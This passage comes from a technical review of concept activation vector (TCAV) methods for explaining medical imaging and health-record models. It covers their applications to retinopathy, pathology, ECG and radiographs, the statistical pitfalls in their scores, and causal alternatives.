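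With many runs, even a small difference from 0.5 becomes statistically significant. If the scores have a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.2, t is 0.67 after 20 runs, which is not significant, and 3.35 after 500 runs (p ≈ 0.001). The test shows that a score is consistent across random comparison sets, not that the concept has a large effect. Its p-value does not account for variation from the choice of concept examples or classifier. *α-TCAV* (2026) attributes some of the instability of scores to the all-or-nothing count of signs.

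### Photographs with captions

To test whether TCAV gives the right answer, Kim and colleagues needed networks for which they roughly knew what the predictions relied on. They wrote a caption on each photograph in a set of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks, each on a version of the data with a different share of the captions replaced by random words. A network could learn to use the object, the caption or both. Its accuracy on photographs without captions gave an approximate ground truth, because a network that relied on captions should do badly without them.

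All four networks recognised cabs mainly from the image, and the TCAV score for the image concept was high in each. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the image as the captions became less reliable, and the image concept's score rose too. This is good evidence that TCAV can distinguish two competing cues. However, both cues were visually obvious and the researchers could build clean examples of each, whereas clinical concepts are rarely so easy to separate.

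Kim and colleagues also showed heatmaps from two of the networks to 50 online workers, who rated how important the image and the caption were to the model. The workers identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. This counts against using such heatmaps to judge which cue matters more to a model. It does not show that people read TCAV scores better, because the researchers compared the scores with the ground truth themselves instead of asking the workers to interpret them.

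### A model that grades diabetic retinopathy

Kim and colleagues then applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from 0 (none) to 4 (proliferative, with new blood vessels growing). For level 4, the scores were high for signs doctors use to diagnose that level and low for a sign irrelevant to it.

For level 1, the score was high for microaneurysms, as expected, but also for a sign more typical of level 2, which the study labels HMA and describes as aneurysms. The model also often graded level 1 images as level 2. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to de-emphasise HMA for level 1.

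Kim and colleagues present the high score as consistent with the over-grading, but the score does not explain the over-grading. The score for level 1 measures the effect of HMA on the level 1 logit, while over-grading occurs when the level 2 logit is higher than the level 1 logit. If a step towards HMA raises the level 1 logit by 1 and the level 2 logit by 3, the image moves towards level 2. If the rises are 3 and 1 instead, the image moves towards level 1, but the TCAV score for level 1 is the same in both cases. A more direct test would calculate the derivative of the difference between the two logits on level 1 images. Kim and colleagues did not try the doctor's proposed change, and it might not correct the error, because weakening the effect of HMA on the level 1 logit would leave the level 2 logit as high as before.

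### TCAV and concept bottleneck models

Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, also studied this disease, using public data and six signs: microaneurysms, haemorrhages, hard exudates, soft exudates, abnormal small vessels within the retina (IRMA) and new vessels. For each sign, they used 45 images with it and 45 without it, and repeated the calculation with 20 different sets of images without it. They balanced the other signs between the two groups so that, for example, a CAV for haemorrhages would not also point towards exudates.

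Most of the scores agreed with the grading criteria. Microaneurysms ranked highest for level 1, where they should be the only abnormality, and new vessels ranked highest for level 4. The exception was level 2, where IRMA ranked highest although doctors mainly associate it with level 3. Storås and Sundgaard checked the images and found that several labeled level 2 did contain IRMA. The model may have learned this association from its labels, and the TCAV score identified a feature of the data that a clinician could check.

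Some of the agreement could be luck. Storås and Sundgaard counted any score with a p-value below 0.05 as significant, and at that threshold about one of 24 tests (six signs at four levels) would pass by chance. They also found that cropping the concept images to the area around each sign made no significant difference to the results, but the smallest crop was 520 × 520 pixels, so low-resolution images hardly changed.

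The study compared TCAV with concept bottleneck models, which first predict the concepts and then compute the grade only from those predictions. A bottleneck model makes its use of concepts explicit, but it needs training images with labels for each concept. Only FGADR, a collection of 1,842 images, had labels for both the grade and all six signs. A version with four signs could use more images. The ordinary network needed only grades, so it could learn from more than 33,800 images.

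| Model | Accuracy, four collections | Balanced accuracy, four collections | Accuracy, FGADR | Balanced accuracy, FGADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, explained with TCAV | 81.2% | 62.3% | 66.7% | 55.2% |
| Bottleneck model, four signs | 71.9% | 44.8% | 52.9% | 51.7% |
| Bottleneck model, six signs | 24.8% | 39.9% | 55.0% | 56.0% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the five grades. It is the more useful figure here because about 68% of the images in the four collections show no retinopathy. On FGADR, the six-sign bottleneck model matched the ordinary network's balanced accuracy. Its sharp drop on the combined images is probably due more to its small training set than to the bottleneck itself.

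The advantage of a bottleneck model is that a clinician can correct a concept and see the grade change. In one example, the model missed the new vessels in a level 4 eye and graded it as level 3, and correcting that concept gave the right grade. When Storås and Sundgaard corrected the wrong concepts in the images that the model had misgraded, balanced accuracy on FGADR rose from 56.0% to 69.4%. But a clinician would not know in advance which images the model had misgraded. When Storås and Sundgaard corrected the wrong concepts in all the test images, balanced accuracy rose only to 59.0%, and plain accuracy fell from 55.0% to 54.0%.

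### Regression concept vectors for measured values

Many clinical concepts are measurements, and splitting them into "present" and "absent" discards information. Pathologists who grade breast cancer, for example, assess how large the cell nuclei are and how much they vary. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, replaced the classifier with a linear regression. For each image, they measured a value c, such as the average area of the nuclei, and looked for the vector v that best predicts it from the activation vector:

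c(x) = v · f(x) + error

The regression concept vector is v scaled to length 1, and it points in the direction in which the measurement rises fastest. The directional derivative along this vector shows whether the predicted probability of tumour rises or falls as the nuclei get larger.

Graziani and colleagues also proposed an alternative to the TCAV score, called bidirectional relevance:

Br = R² × (μ/σ)

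Here R² comes from the regression, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the derivatives. Dividing all the results by the largest absolute value keeps Br between −1 and 1. A negative value means the measurement pushes the prediction away from tumour.

They learned the vectors from 300 patches of breast tissue in which experts had outlined the nuclei, and tested a network that was about 92% accurate at recognising tumour. Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Concept attribution*, report these scores for the same application:

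| Measure of the nuclei | TCAV score | Br |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Contrast (differences between nearby grey values) | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Angular second moment (uniformity of texture) | 0.05 | −0.53 |
| Correlation (how closely nearby grey values are related) | 0.01 | −1 |

The results for texture fit the grading guidelines, in which dark, irregular nuclei suggest cancer. Larger nuclei raised the predicted probability of tumour in only 34% of patches, but Br for area is positive, so the average derivative must be positive too. This can happen if the rises are larger than the falls, because the TCAV score counts only the signs of the derivatives. For instance, derivatives of 5, −1 and −1 give a TCAV score of 1/3 and a mean of 1.

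Br does not measure the size of an effect. If every derivative were a thousand times smaller, μ and σ would shrink by the same factor and Br would stay the same. A tiny effect that is nearly constant across images can produce a very large Br, because σ is close to zero. An analyst who wants to know how much a concept matters should also report the mean derivative.

Including R² helps remove concepts that the layer does not represent. For the Euler number, which counts objects minus holes, the regression fitted poorly and varied between runs. In a test with 30 repetitions, the p-value was 0.01 for the TCAV score but 1.0 for Br.

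R² can overstate how well the regression fits. In the first layer of the breast cancer network, with 64 pooled values and 300 patches, R² for nuclear area was 0.34, but adjusting for the number of variables reduced it to 0.16. Pooling by taking each channel's maximum raised R² for area from 0.46 to 0.60 in the deepest layer that Graziani and colleagues tested, but lowered it from 0.32 to zero in an early layer. They had more data for retinopathy of prematurity, a disease of the retinal vessels in premature babies, and a regression with a penalty on large weights reached an R² of 0.81 for average vessel diameter.

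The 2020 paper also extends Br to models with several classes. The extension calculates a concept's effect on each class's logit for the images of every class, which gives a square table. In a retinopathy model, one cell would hold the effect of HMA on the level 2 logit in level 1 images, which Kim and colleagues' score doesn't measure.

### Concepts that develop over time in health records

A concept in a health record, such as worsening kidney function, may develop over many hours. In *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020) adapted TCAV to a model that processes intensive care records hour by hour and predicts acute kidney injury within the next 48 hours. The model's AUROC was 0.798.

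To build a CAV, Mincu and colleagues chose a time window in which the concept was present and compared the model's vectors with those of control patients. They tried the last hour of the window, every hour, and the change from start to end. The CAV built from every hour worked best at other times in the stay. They matched the two groups on age, sex, length of stay, deaths in hospital and time from admission to the kidney injury, so that the CAV would not simply separate sicker patients from healthier ones.

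They then measured a concept's presence and its influence separately. Presence is the cosine similarity between the CAV and the change in a patient's vector over the past 24 hours. Influence is the directional derivative. The two can differ, since a prediction may be sensitive to infection even in a patient who has none.

In simulated data with two concepts and two outputs, only the concept that determined an output had a clear influence on it. In the real records, the results varied:

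| Concept | How they defined it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | Patients who went from normal function to stage 2 injury | Positive influence throughout |
| Antibiotics | Any of 18 drugs, as a stand-in for bacterial infection | Some influence; the CAV had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73 |
| NSAIDs | Anti-inflammatory drugs that can harm the kidneys | Small, unclear influence |
| Sex | Women compared with men, all with kidney injury | No significant CAV; AUROC of 0.45 to 0.62 |

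Mincu and colleagues included the kidney injury concept as a check, because it is almost the same as what the model predicts. For the NSAID concept, both groups of patients developed a kidney injury, so the CAV represents only what distinguishes those who had taken the drugs from the others. The researchers did not know whether the drugs had caused any of the injuries.

In one patient, the vector moved towards the antibiotics concept near the time of the kidney injury, not when the patient received the drugs. The CAV therefore detected more than a prescription, though not necessarily an infection. Mincu and colleagues warn that the model may still use sex despite the negative result, which could have come from overly varied patients or a badly chosen time window. An analyst can also get a misleading positive result by adjusting the examples and the window until the expected concept appears.

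They calculated the derivative of the predicted probability instead of the logit, which changes the derivative's size but not its sign. The derivative of a probability p is the derivative of the logit multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. A concept's influence may therefore seem smaller when the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1, even if its effect on the logit has not changed.

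### Concept vectors from text

Innani and colleagues see the work of collecting examples as necessary for explanations that clinicians can audit directly. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reduces this work by having another model label the images. In *TextCAVs*, Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024) make a CAV from a written description instead of concept images.

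Their method uses a model such as BiomedCLIP, which places images and text in the same latent space. They pass a large set of images through both BiomedCLIP and the model they want to explain, and train a linear map M that converts BiomedCLIP's vectors into the other model's vectors. A second map converts them back, and the training penalises any vector, including those from text, that does not return to where it started. If t is BiomedCLIP's vector for a phrase, the CAV is

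v = M(t)

After this training, an analyst can test a new concept by typing it. Nicolson and colleagues work with the layer just before the output, where every image has the same derivative, so the usual TCAV score could only be 0 or 1. They therefore rank concepts by the size of the derivative.

To test the method, the researchers created a shortcut by removing from a collection of chest radiographs every patient who had atelectasis but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. They trained a network on the rest, ranked 5,000 sentences from radiology reports by their effect on the atelectasis logit, and compared the top 50 with those for a network trained on the full collection.

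| | Full collection | Planted shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 sentences about atelectasis | 28 | 2 |
| Top 50 sentences about support devices | 13 | 44 |
| AUROC for atelectasis, ordinary test set | 0.73 | 0.68 |

On test images with the same bias, the second network's AUROC was 0.81. A hospital that tested it only on such images would have thought it was the better network, but the list of sentences showed what was wrong.

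The ordinary network is harder to interpret. Thirteen of its top 50 sentences also mentioned devices. The network may use devices as a cue, the map between the two models may be imprecise, or the gradient may be noisy, and Nicolson and colleagues could not tell which. The radiograph test was also easier than a real investigation because they knew what bias to look for. In a competition with ordinary photographs, however, they used the method to identify all four faults that the organisers had secretly planted in a network.

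### ECG and endoscopy models

*Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026) notes that TCAV describes a model's behaviour across a whole class, whereas most explanations in medical imaging concern a single prediction. A developer or regulator might use a class-wide score to check a product against medical knowledge. *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) did this for AiTiALVSD, software that uses an ECG to detect a weakly pumping heart. The software's AUROC was 0.919 in 681 patients at a Korean hospital. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the software.

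Lee and colleagues built nine concepts from labelled ECGs in a public collection and calculated scores at four stages of the network. At the first stage, left bundle branch block, a delay in the signal to the left ventricle, scored 0.984 (95% confidence interval 0.978 to 0.990). Atrial fibrillation or flutter scored 0.974, abnormal T waves 0.964 and a prolonged QT interval 0.922.

These scores show that the software's output usually moves in a medically sensible direction. They do not show that bundle branch block matters more than a prolonged QT interval, since a concept can have a higher score but a smaller effect. The narrow confidence interval comes from repeated runs of the test and gives little information about the size of the effect. Lee and colleagues also suggest, based on the first stage's higher scores, that it extracts more of the relevant features, but a probe at each stage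 would test that better.

All nine concepts were known signs of heart failure risk, and Lee and colleagues compared them with random ECGs that lacked those signs. A stronger test would include a recognisable ECG feature that should not matter, such as interference from the power supply. If that also scored above 0.9, the high scores for the medical concepts would be much less reassuring.

Other recent applications use concepts that are close to what the model predicts. *ExECG* (2026), an open-source toolkit, gave high scores for the concept of atrial fibrillation in a model that detects it. Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, tested a network that sorts endoscopy images into normal and abnormal. The polyp concept scored 1 for abnormal images and 0 for normal ones with all 20 pairs of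 example sets, but every abnormal image in that test contained a polyp and no normal image did. The surgical instrument concept was more informative because instruments appeared in both groups, so a model that relied on them would be flawed. The score for that concept was not significant.

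## Why concept scores vary and mislead

A TCAV score depends on the analyst's choices, including the random comparison images, the layer and the concept examples. Changing one of them can make a concept that seemed to raise a model's logit appear to lower it.

### New random images, new score

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how much a CAV changes when the analyst keeps the concept images but draws new random ones. They proved that for logistic regression the variance of the CAV, summed over its coordinates, falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. Their experiments on images, tables and text, with N between 10 and 300, closely matched this result.

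The TCAV score often keeps varying as the number of random images, N, grows. In the heart failure example from the previous section, the CAV was (1, 0) and the derivatives for patients A, B and C were 1, 0 and −1. Suppose one batch of random images tilts the CAV slightly, to (1, 0.01). The derivatives become 0.96, −0.05 and −1.06, and the score is 1/3. If another batch tilts it to (1, −0.01), B's derivative becomes 0.05 and the score is 2/3. Using more random images makes the tilt smaller, but the sign of B's derivative still depends on the tilt's direction, so the score still varies between 1/3 and 2/3. Wenkmann and Garreau blame such borderline cases for the score variance that remained in most of their experiments as N grew.

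One recommendation is to average the scores from many runs, each with a modest batch of random images, because the variance of an average over s independent runs falls as 1/s. An analyst who needs a stable CAV, for example to steer a model, should instead put all the random images into one large batch.

Neither approach covers variation from the concept images. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) gives the covariance of a CAV calculated as a difference of means as Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂, where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariances of the comparison and concept vectors and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images. With 50 images of each kind and equal spreads, even unlimited random comparison images would only halve the variance. Repeating the analysis with different subsets of the annotated scans is therefore worthwhile too.

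How much a score varies also depends on how the CAV is fitted. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, compared the difference of means with a linear support vector machine, the classifier that TCAV software commonly uses. In a ResNet-50 network trained to recognise melanoma, the average standard deviation of the scores was 0.27 with the support vector machine and 0.11 with the difference of means. A support vector machine sets its boundary by the few cases closest to it, so a new batch can move the boundary a lot, whereas a mean gives every case equal weight. Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, also found that a classifier's loss stays fairly low when its direction rotates, so quite different directions can fit the same examples almost equally well. But a low standard deviation shows only that a score is repeatable, since a CAV that pointed in the same wrong direction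 in every run would have a standard deviation of zero.

### Partial votes in α-TCAV

An ordinary TCAV score counts each patient as 0 or 1. *α-TCAV* gives each patient a partial vote instead:

Φ(cS/τ)

Here Φ is the same function as in the AUROC formula, S is the patient's derivative, and τ is the standard deviation of S caused by sampling noise in the CAV. If z is the patient's gradient and Σ is the covariance of the CAV, τ² = zᵀΣz. The constant c controls how sharply the votes separate.

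If the tilt in the example has a standard deviation of 0.01, τ is 0.04 for patient A, 0.05 for B and 0.06 for C. A's derivative is about 25 times its τ, so A's vote is practically 1, and C's is practically 0. With c = 1, B's vote is 0.84 for one tilt and 0.16 for the other, so the scores are 0.61 and 0.39 instead of 2/3 and 1/3.

With c = 1, a vote is the probability that the patient's true derivative is positive, if positive and negative values were equally plausible beforehand. The other recommended value, 1/√(s − 1), gives the same average score as s separate runs. For ten runs, c is 1/3, B's votes become 0.63 and 0.37, and the scores are 0.54 and 0.46. With this c, the variance of a vote is about 0.016 when the true derivative is zero, compared with 0.025 for the average of ten ordinary runs.

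The method reduces the instability but doesn't remove it. As the number of images grows, τ shrinks as fast as B's derivative, so B's vote varies as much as before. With c = 1, the vote is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

*α-TCAV* also recommends estimating a single CAV and its covariance from all the images instead of splitting them over several runs, contrary to Wenkmann and Garreau. The mathematical case for this is good, but it assumes normally distributed CAVs with a known covariance, and the main experiment used photographs of birds. With a few dozen annotated scans, the estimate of τ may be unreliable, so repeated runs are still a sensible check. Like the ordinary score, the partial votes do not measure the size of an effect, so even a derivative of 0.001 gets a vote of almost 1 if τ is 0.0001.

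### Scores stuck at 0 or 1

A CAV can score only 0 or 1 when just a linear layer follows, because the gradient is then the same for every patient. If the logit is h = 2a + b, for example, the gradient is always (2, 1). Every patient's derivative is therefore 2 along the CAV (1, 0), which scores 1, and −0.4 along the CAV (−0.6, 0.8), which scores 0. The score shows only whether the angle between the CAV and the weights is smaller than 90 degrees, so concepts at 5 and 89 degrees both score 1.

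Choosing the layer just before average pooling does not help, because each position's weight is still the same for every image. If that layer has 100 grid positions, pooling gives each one a hundredth of its channel's weight.

In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) show how common the problem can be. They ran the TCAV program in Captum, a widely available software library, on 13 classifiers of skin images, using its default settings and a layer near the output. They found that 95.8% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1.

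Averaging over runs can hide this. If 16 of 20 runs score 1, the concept raises the logit for every patient in those runs, and if the other four score 0, it raises the logit for none in them. The mean is 0.8, which a reader would probably take to mean that the concept raises the logit for 80% of patients. The usual t-test gives t = 3.3, which is significant. If all 20 runs score 1, the standard deviation is zero and t is undefined.

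At such a layer, the size of the derivative is more informative than the score, so TextCAVs ranks concepts by it. Another option is the cosine similarity between the CAV and the weights, which Rahman and colleagues used to break ties in their own TCAV program. To see how the effect varies between patients, an analyst has to choose an earlier layer, with non-linear steps after it.

### Layers that disagree

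In earlier layers, the same concept can have opposite scores at two depths. For *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) created Elements, a set of artificial images of shapes in which they controlled what defined each class. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next. The CAVs were more than 93% accurate at recognising shapes in every layer, so a failure to detect crosses does not explain the contradiction.

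To measure how often layers disagree, Nicolson and colleagues calculated

|2(p − 0.5)|

where p is the share of layers whose score is above the average for random CAVs. The result is 1 if all the layers agree, 0.5 if three out of four do, and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a network trained on ordinary photographs. However, 23% of the results for Elements and 14% of those for photographs were 0.5 or lower.

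CAVs at two different layers rarely have the same effect. Suppose the network squares a number between one layer and the next. Adding 1 at the first layer changes the result by 3 if the number was 1 (from 1 to 4) and by 5 if it was 2 (from 4 to 9), so no single step at the second layer can match it for both inputs. Nicolson and colleagues proved that two CAVs can have the same effect for every input only if the function between the layers is linear, apart from a part that repeats exactly with each step along the first CAV, and a trained network is very unlikely to have this form. They suggest that CAVs at different layers capture different aspects of a concept, and recommend testing several layers.

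Aslam and colleagues instead recommend the penultimate layer, which in these image networks is the pooled vector just before the output weights. Because the gradient there is constant, their method, E-TCAV, needs only the sign of one dot product, w · v, where w is the class's weights and v is the CAV. This cut computing time by 13% to 32%. They argue that scores from this layer can also replace those from the few layers before it, because the scores mostly agree. They define agreement as 1 minus the absolute difference between two layers' scores, averaged over concepts. The table shows the range of agreement over five earlier layers in networks trained to recognise melanoma.

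| Network | Agreement, difference of means | Agreement, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.72 to 1.00 | 0.69 to 0.79 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.89 to 1.00 | 0.68 to 0.76 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.55 to 0.95 | 0.82 to 0.87 |

These figures overstate the agreement between layers. A layer where every concept scored 0.5 would still have an agreement of 0.5 with the penultimate layer, whose scores are all zero or one, so the lowest value for DenseNet-121 means very little. Some of the agreement is also automatic. In ResNet-50, the pooled vector is the average of the last convolutional layer's output, so the two must have identical scores when the difference of means is used on the same images.

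The results also depend on the task. On ordinary photographs, agreement between layers in ResNet-50, using the difference of means, fell to 0.66 one layer further back and to 0.24 at the earliest layer tested. Aslam and colleagues recommend the support vector machine for this task because its scores agree better between layers, but that agreement does not show that the scores are right. The penultimate layer is reasonable for studying the final step of a prediction, as long as the analyst reports derivatives, but it is a poor substitute for testing the earlier layers when the concept is a fine texture or a small lesion.

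### Concepts that occur together

If two concepts usually appear in the same images, their CAVs may point in similar directions, and a score for one will partly measure the other. Nicolson and colleagues, who call this entanglement, trained networks on three versions of the Elements dataset. When colour and shape were unrelated, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. When only triangles could be red, the two CAVs were slightly similar, and when red and triangles always occurred together, the CAVs were almost the same.

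In the second version, "red" had a high score for the class "striped triangles", although only stripes and shape determined the label. Nicolson and colleagues consider this score misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles and so probably did not need the colour. However, every red shape in this version was a triangle, so the network could have used red as extra evidence and still recognised triangles of other colours. Recolouring the shapes and measuring the change in the logit would show whether the network used red.

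Concepts that exclude each other become entangled too. The CAV for "red" often pointed away from the CAVs for "blue" and "green", so it also represented "not blue" and "not green". Similarly, a CAV for one type of lesion could represent the absence of the other types.

Balancing the other findings between the concept and comparison images reduces the problem. Storås and Sundgaard did this for signs of retinopathy. Nicolson and colleagues also suggest comparing the CAVs with medical knowledge. For example, regular and irregular streaks in a skin lesion have opposite meanings, so their CAVs should be less similar to each other than to the CAVs for other signs. In their test on a melanoma classifier, entanglement made the results impossible to interpret.

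### When the classifier points away from the concept

Variation unrelated to the concept can also make a CAV point in the wrong direction. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) call such variation a distractor in *Navigating Neural Space*. In the six-patient example, a classifier with a weak penalty finds a direction close to (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), because that direction cancels variation that the groups share.

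This can reverse a score. Suppose the logit is a + 2b. A step along (1, 0), the direction between the group means, raises the logit for every patient, so the TCAV score is 1. A step along (1, −1) lowers the logit for every patient, so the score is 0.

Pahde and colleagues propose pattern-based CAVs, which reverse the regression. Instead of predicting the label from the activation vector, they predict each coordinate of the vector from the label. The resulting direction is proportional to

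Σ (aᵢ − ā)(tᵢ − t̄)

where aᵢ is the vector of image i, tᵢ is 1 if the image has the concept and −1 if it doesn't, and ā and t̄ are the averages. For the six patients the sum is (9, 0), which gives the direction (1, 0). For any yes-or-no concept, the method gives the difference of means.

To test the method, Pahde and colleagues added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma images in one collection and, in another collection, brightened 20% of the hand radiographs from one age group. They passed the same images through the network with and without the artefact to measure how it changed the activation vector. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, the pattern-based CAVs were closer to the true change than those from a support vector machine, although the support vector machine was better at separating images with the artefact from those without it. A CAV that detects a concept accurately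 may therefore still point in a different direction from the change the concept causes.

The advantage may disappear when findings occur together. In the earlier example of atelectasis and consolidation, which the model stored on separate axes, the difference of means for atelectasis was (1, 0.6) instead of (1, 0) because many of the patients had both. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 affected each axis, a linear classifier that accounts for the variation within each group would find a direction of about (1, 0.12), which is much closer to the true direction. Pattern-based CAVs handle unrelated variation well, but they still need balanced examples.

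### Concepts that form several clusters

No single direction can represent a concept whose examples lie in separate parts of the latent space. In the earlier PQ interval example, patients with intervals of 100 and 220 milliseconds were abnormal, while those with intervals of 150, 160 and 170 were normal. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) replaces the CAV with a region, which can have a curved boundary or consist of several pieces.

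Their method uses a kernel, a function that measures how close two vectors are. One choice is exp(−d²/800), where d is the distance, in milliseconds in this example. The concept density at a point is its average closeness to the examples with the concept minus its average closeness to those without it. At 110 milliseconds, the density of "abnormal" is 0.44 − 0.06 = 0.38. At 165 milliseconds, it is 0.01 − 0.90 = −0.89. A point near either abnormal patient therefore has a positive density, even though the normal patients lie between them. Crabbé and van der Schaar train a support vector machine with the same kind of kernel to draw the final boundary.

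The TCAR score is the share of a class's inputs that fall inside the region. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared it with the TCAV score in a network that classified heartbeats as normal or abnormal, using four types of abnormal beat as concepts. The correlation with the true share of a class's heartbeats that had the concept was 0.99 for TCAR and 0.74 for TCAV.

This comparison favours TCAR, which measures how often a concept is present in a class. TCAV instead measures the concept's influence on the output, which can be positive even if the concept is rare. The experiment supports using regions to detect concepts, but a high TCAR score does not mean that the concept affects the output.

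Crabbé and van der Schaar also studied a network that predicted death from prostate cancer, trained on data from a cohort of 171,942 men. The network's vectors separated the five grades of the disease with 90% to 100% accuracy. Its inputs did not include the grade but did include the two Gleason scores from which doctors calculate it, so this is weak evidence that the network learned the grading system on its own. A linear kernel was enough to separate the grades, so the result does not show that curved boundaries are needed.

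### The choice of example images

A CAV depends on the images the analyst chose, which may not represent the concept as a clinician understands it. Wenkmann and Garreau cite Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023), who found that CAVs for the same concept could have low cosine similarity when they came from different image collections.

The comparison images can affect the score as much as the concept examples. For the six invented patients, the difference of means was (3, 0), which gives a score of 1 for the logit a + 2b. If the analyst kept the same model and effusion images but chose comparison patients with an average of (2, 4), the direction would be (3, −2) and the score would be 0.

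When Nicolson and colleagues compared images of skin lesions showing a clinical sign with images of random lesions, the CAVs were only 50% to 65% accurate, little better than guessing. One likely reason is that some of the random lesions also had the sign. The researchers therefore also used images that experts had labelled as lacking it, and found that the choice of comparison images substantially changed what a CAV represented.

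A CAV can also encode the position of a finding. If all the examples of a lung nodule come from the right lung, the CAV may represent right-sided nodules. To check for this in a layer with 10 × 10 positions and 1,024 channels, an analyst can reshape the CAV's 102,400 numbers into the original grid and calculate the length of the 1,024-number vector at each position. Similar lengths everywhere suggest that position does not matter. In tests with stripes on one side of the image, Nicolson and colleagues found lengths near zero in the regions that contributed little to the CAV.

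Someone can also manipulate TCAV scores deliberately, as Schnoor and colleagues demonstrated.

### What to disclose with a TCAV score

A published TCAV result should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the calculation. Rahman and colleagues provide a useful model in the description of their own TCAV program:

| What to report | Their settings |
|---|---|
| Layers | Two per network, with activation values averaged over positions or tokens |
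| Concept images | 100 per set, from the tenth of the training images that another model scored highest for the concept; also sets of 60 images with expert labels |
| Comparison images | Random images from the rest of the same collection |
| Classifier | Logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights; 25% of images held out to measure accuracy |
| Repeats | 20 runs per concept, each with new concept and comparison images |
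| Baseline | 20 runs that compared random sets with each other |
| Significance test | Welch's t-test, corrected for testing seven concepts |
| Images scored | 166 melanomas and 166 benign lesions |

The report should also include the mean and spread of the derivatives, the score at every layer tested, and the cosine similarities between related concepts. Publishing the example images, where privacy rules allow it, lets a clinician judge whether they show the intended sign and what else they have in common. The report should list the concepts that failed the significance test too, so that readers can see how many the analyst tried.

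Concept results may change when a model is retrained, so the exact version of the model matters. Rahman and colleagues compared networks of the same design that differed only in their random training seed. The average rank correlation between the networks' concept results was 0.32 with the researchers' own program and 0.21 with Captum.

The software version also matters. Rahman and colleagues found that Captum 0.9.0 reported CAV accuracies of around 0.5 even when a classifier separated two sets perfectly. The fault did not affect the CAVs or their scores, but an analyst who trusted the reported accuracies would have rejected good CAVs.

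## Testing whether the model uses what it encodes

The triage logit in the six-patient example did not depend on an effusion that the vector encoded. This kind of mismatch is harder to notice when findings tend to occur together. Suppose a network's vector contains two numbers, p and s, where p is 1 if the radiograph shows pneumonia and 0 if not, and s is 1 if it shows a support device, such as a pacemaker, and 0 if not. The logit for pneumonia is 4p − 2 and the logit for devices is 4s − 2. The vector encodes devices perfectly, but erasing a pacemaker from the image would not change the pneumonia logit.

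### Why correlated concepts mislead

The pneumonia output may still appear to depend on devices. Suppose that 80% of patients with a device have pneumonia, compared with 20% of those without one. The network gives a probability of 0.88 to patients with pneumonia and 0.12 to the rest, so its average output is 0.73 with a device and 0.27 without.

TCAV fails in the same way here. The difference of means between patients with and without a device is (0.6, 1), because the patients with devices have more pneumonia. A step in that direction raises p, so the pneumonia logit rises for every patient and the TCAV score for devices is 1.

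To avoid this error, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, compare each image with a version of itself. They define the causal concept effect as

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(I) is the classifier's output for image I, E is the average, and do(C = 1) means adding the concept C to the image and changing nothing else. In the invented network, adding or removing a device doesn't change the pneumonia output, so the effect is zero.

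Goyal and colleagues tested the idea on images they could edit exactly. In one set, each image showed a red or green bar, and a network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Another set contained photographs of bathrooms and showers, some with an object pasted in. The table compares the true effect of the colour or object with two scores that involve no editing.

| How often the concept appears in the two classes | True effect | Difference in average output | TCAV score |
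|---|---|---|---|
| Red bars: 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Red bars: 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object: 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object: 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The TCAV scores and the true effects are on different scales. More seriously, the score does not distinguish a network that uses colour from one that ignores it. The network trained with 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars red ignored colour, and the network trained on a 99% and 1% split used it, but both had a TCAV score of 1.00.

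Most clinical images can't be edited so cleanly, so Goyal and colleagues trained a generator that draws an image from a class label, a concept label and a list of random numbers. Changing only the concept label gives a pair of images to compare. On the bars with the 99% and 1% split, this method estimated the effect at 0.59, compared with the true 0.58. A variant that starts from a real image and redraws it with the concept reversed gave only 0.30.

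A generator can learn the same correlations as the classifier, for instance by drawing pneumonia whenever it draws a device. Goyal and colleagues therefore recommend checking the generator by estimating two effects whose approximate sizes are known in advance. The class label should have a large effect on the classifier's output for that class, and a meaningless label assigned at random should have almost none. A generator that fails either check is probably unreliable, but one that passes both may still be wrong about other concepts.

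### Steering Harrison.Rad 1.5

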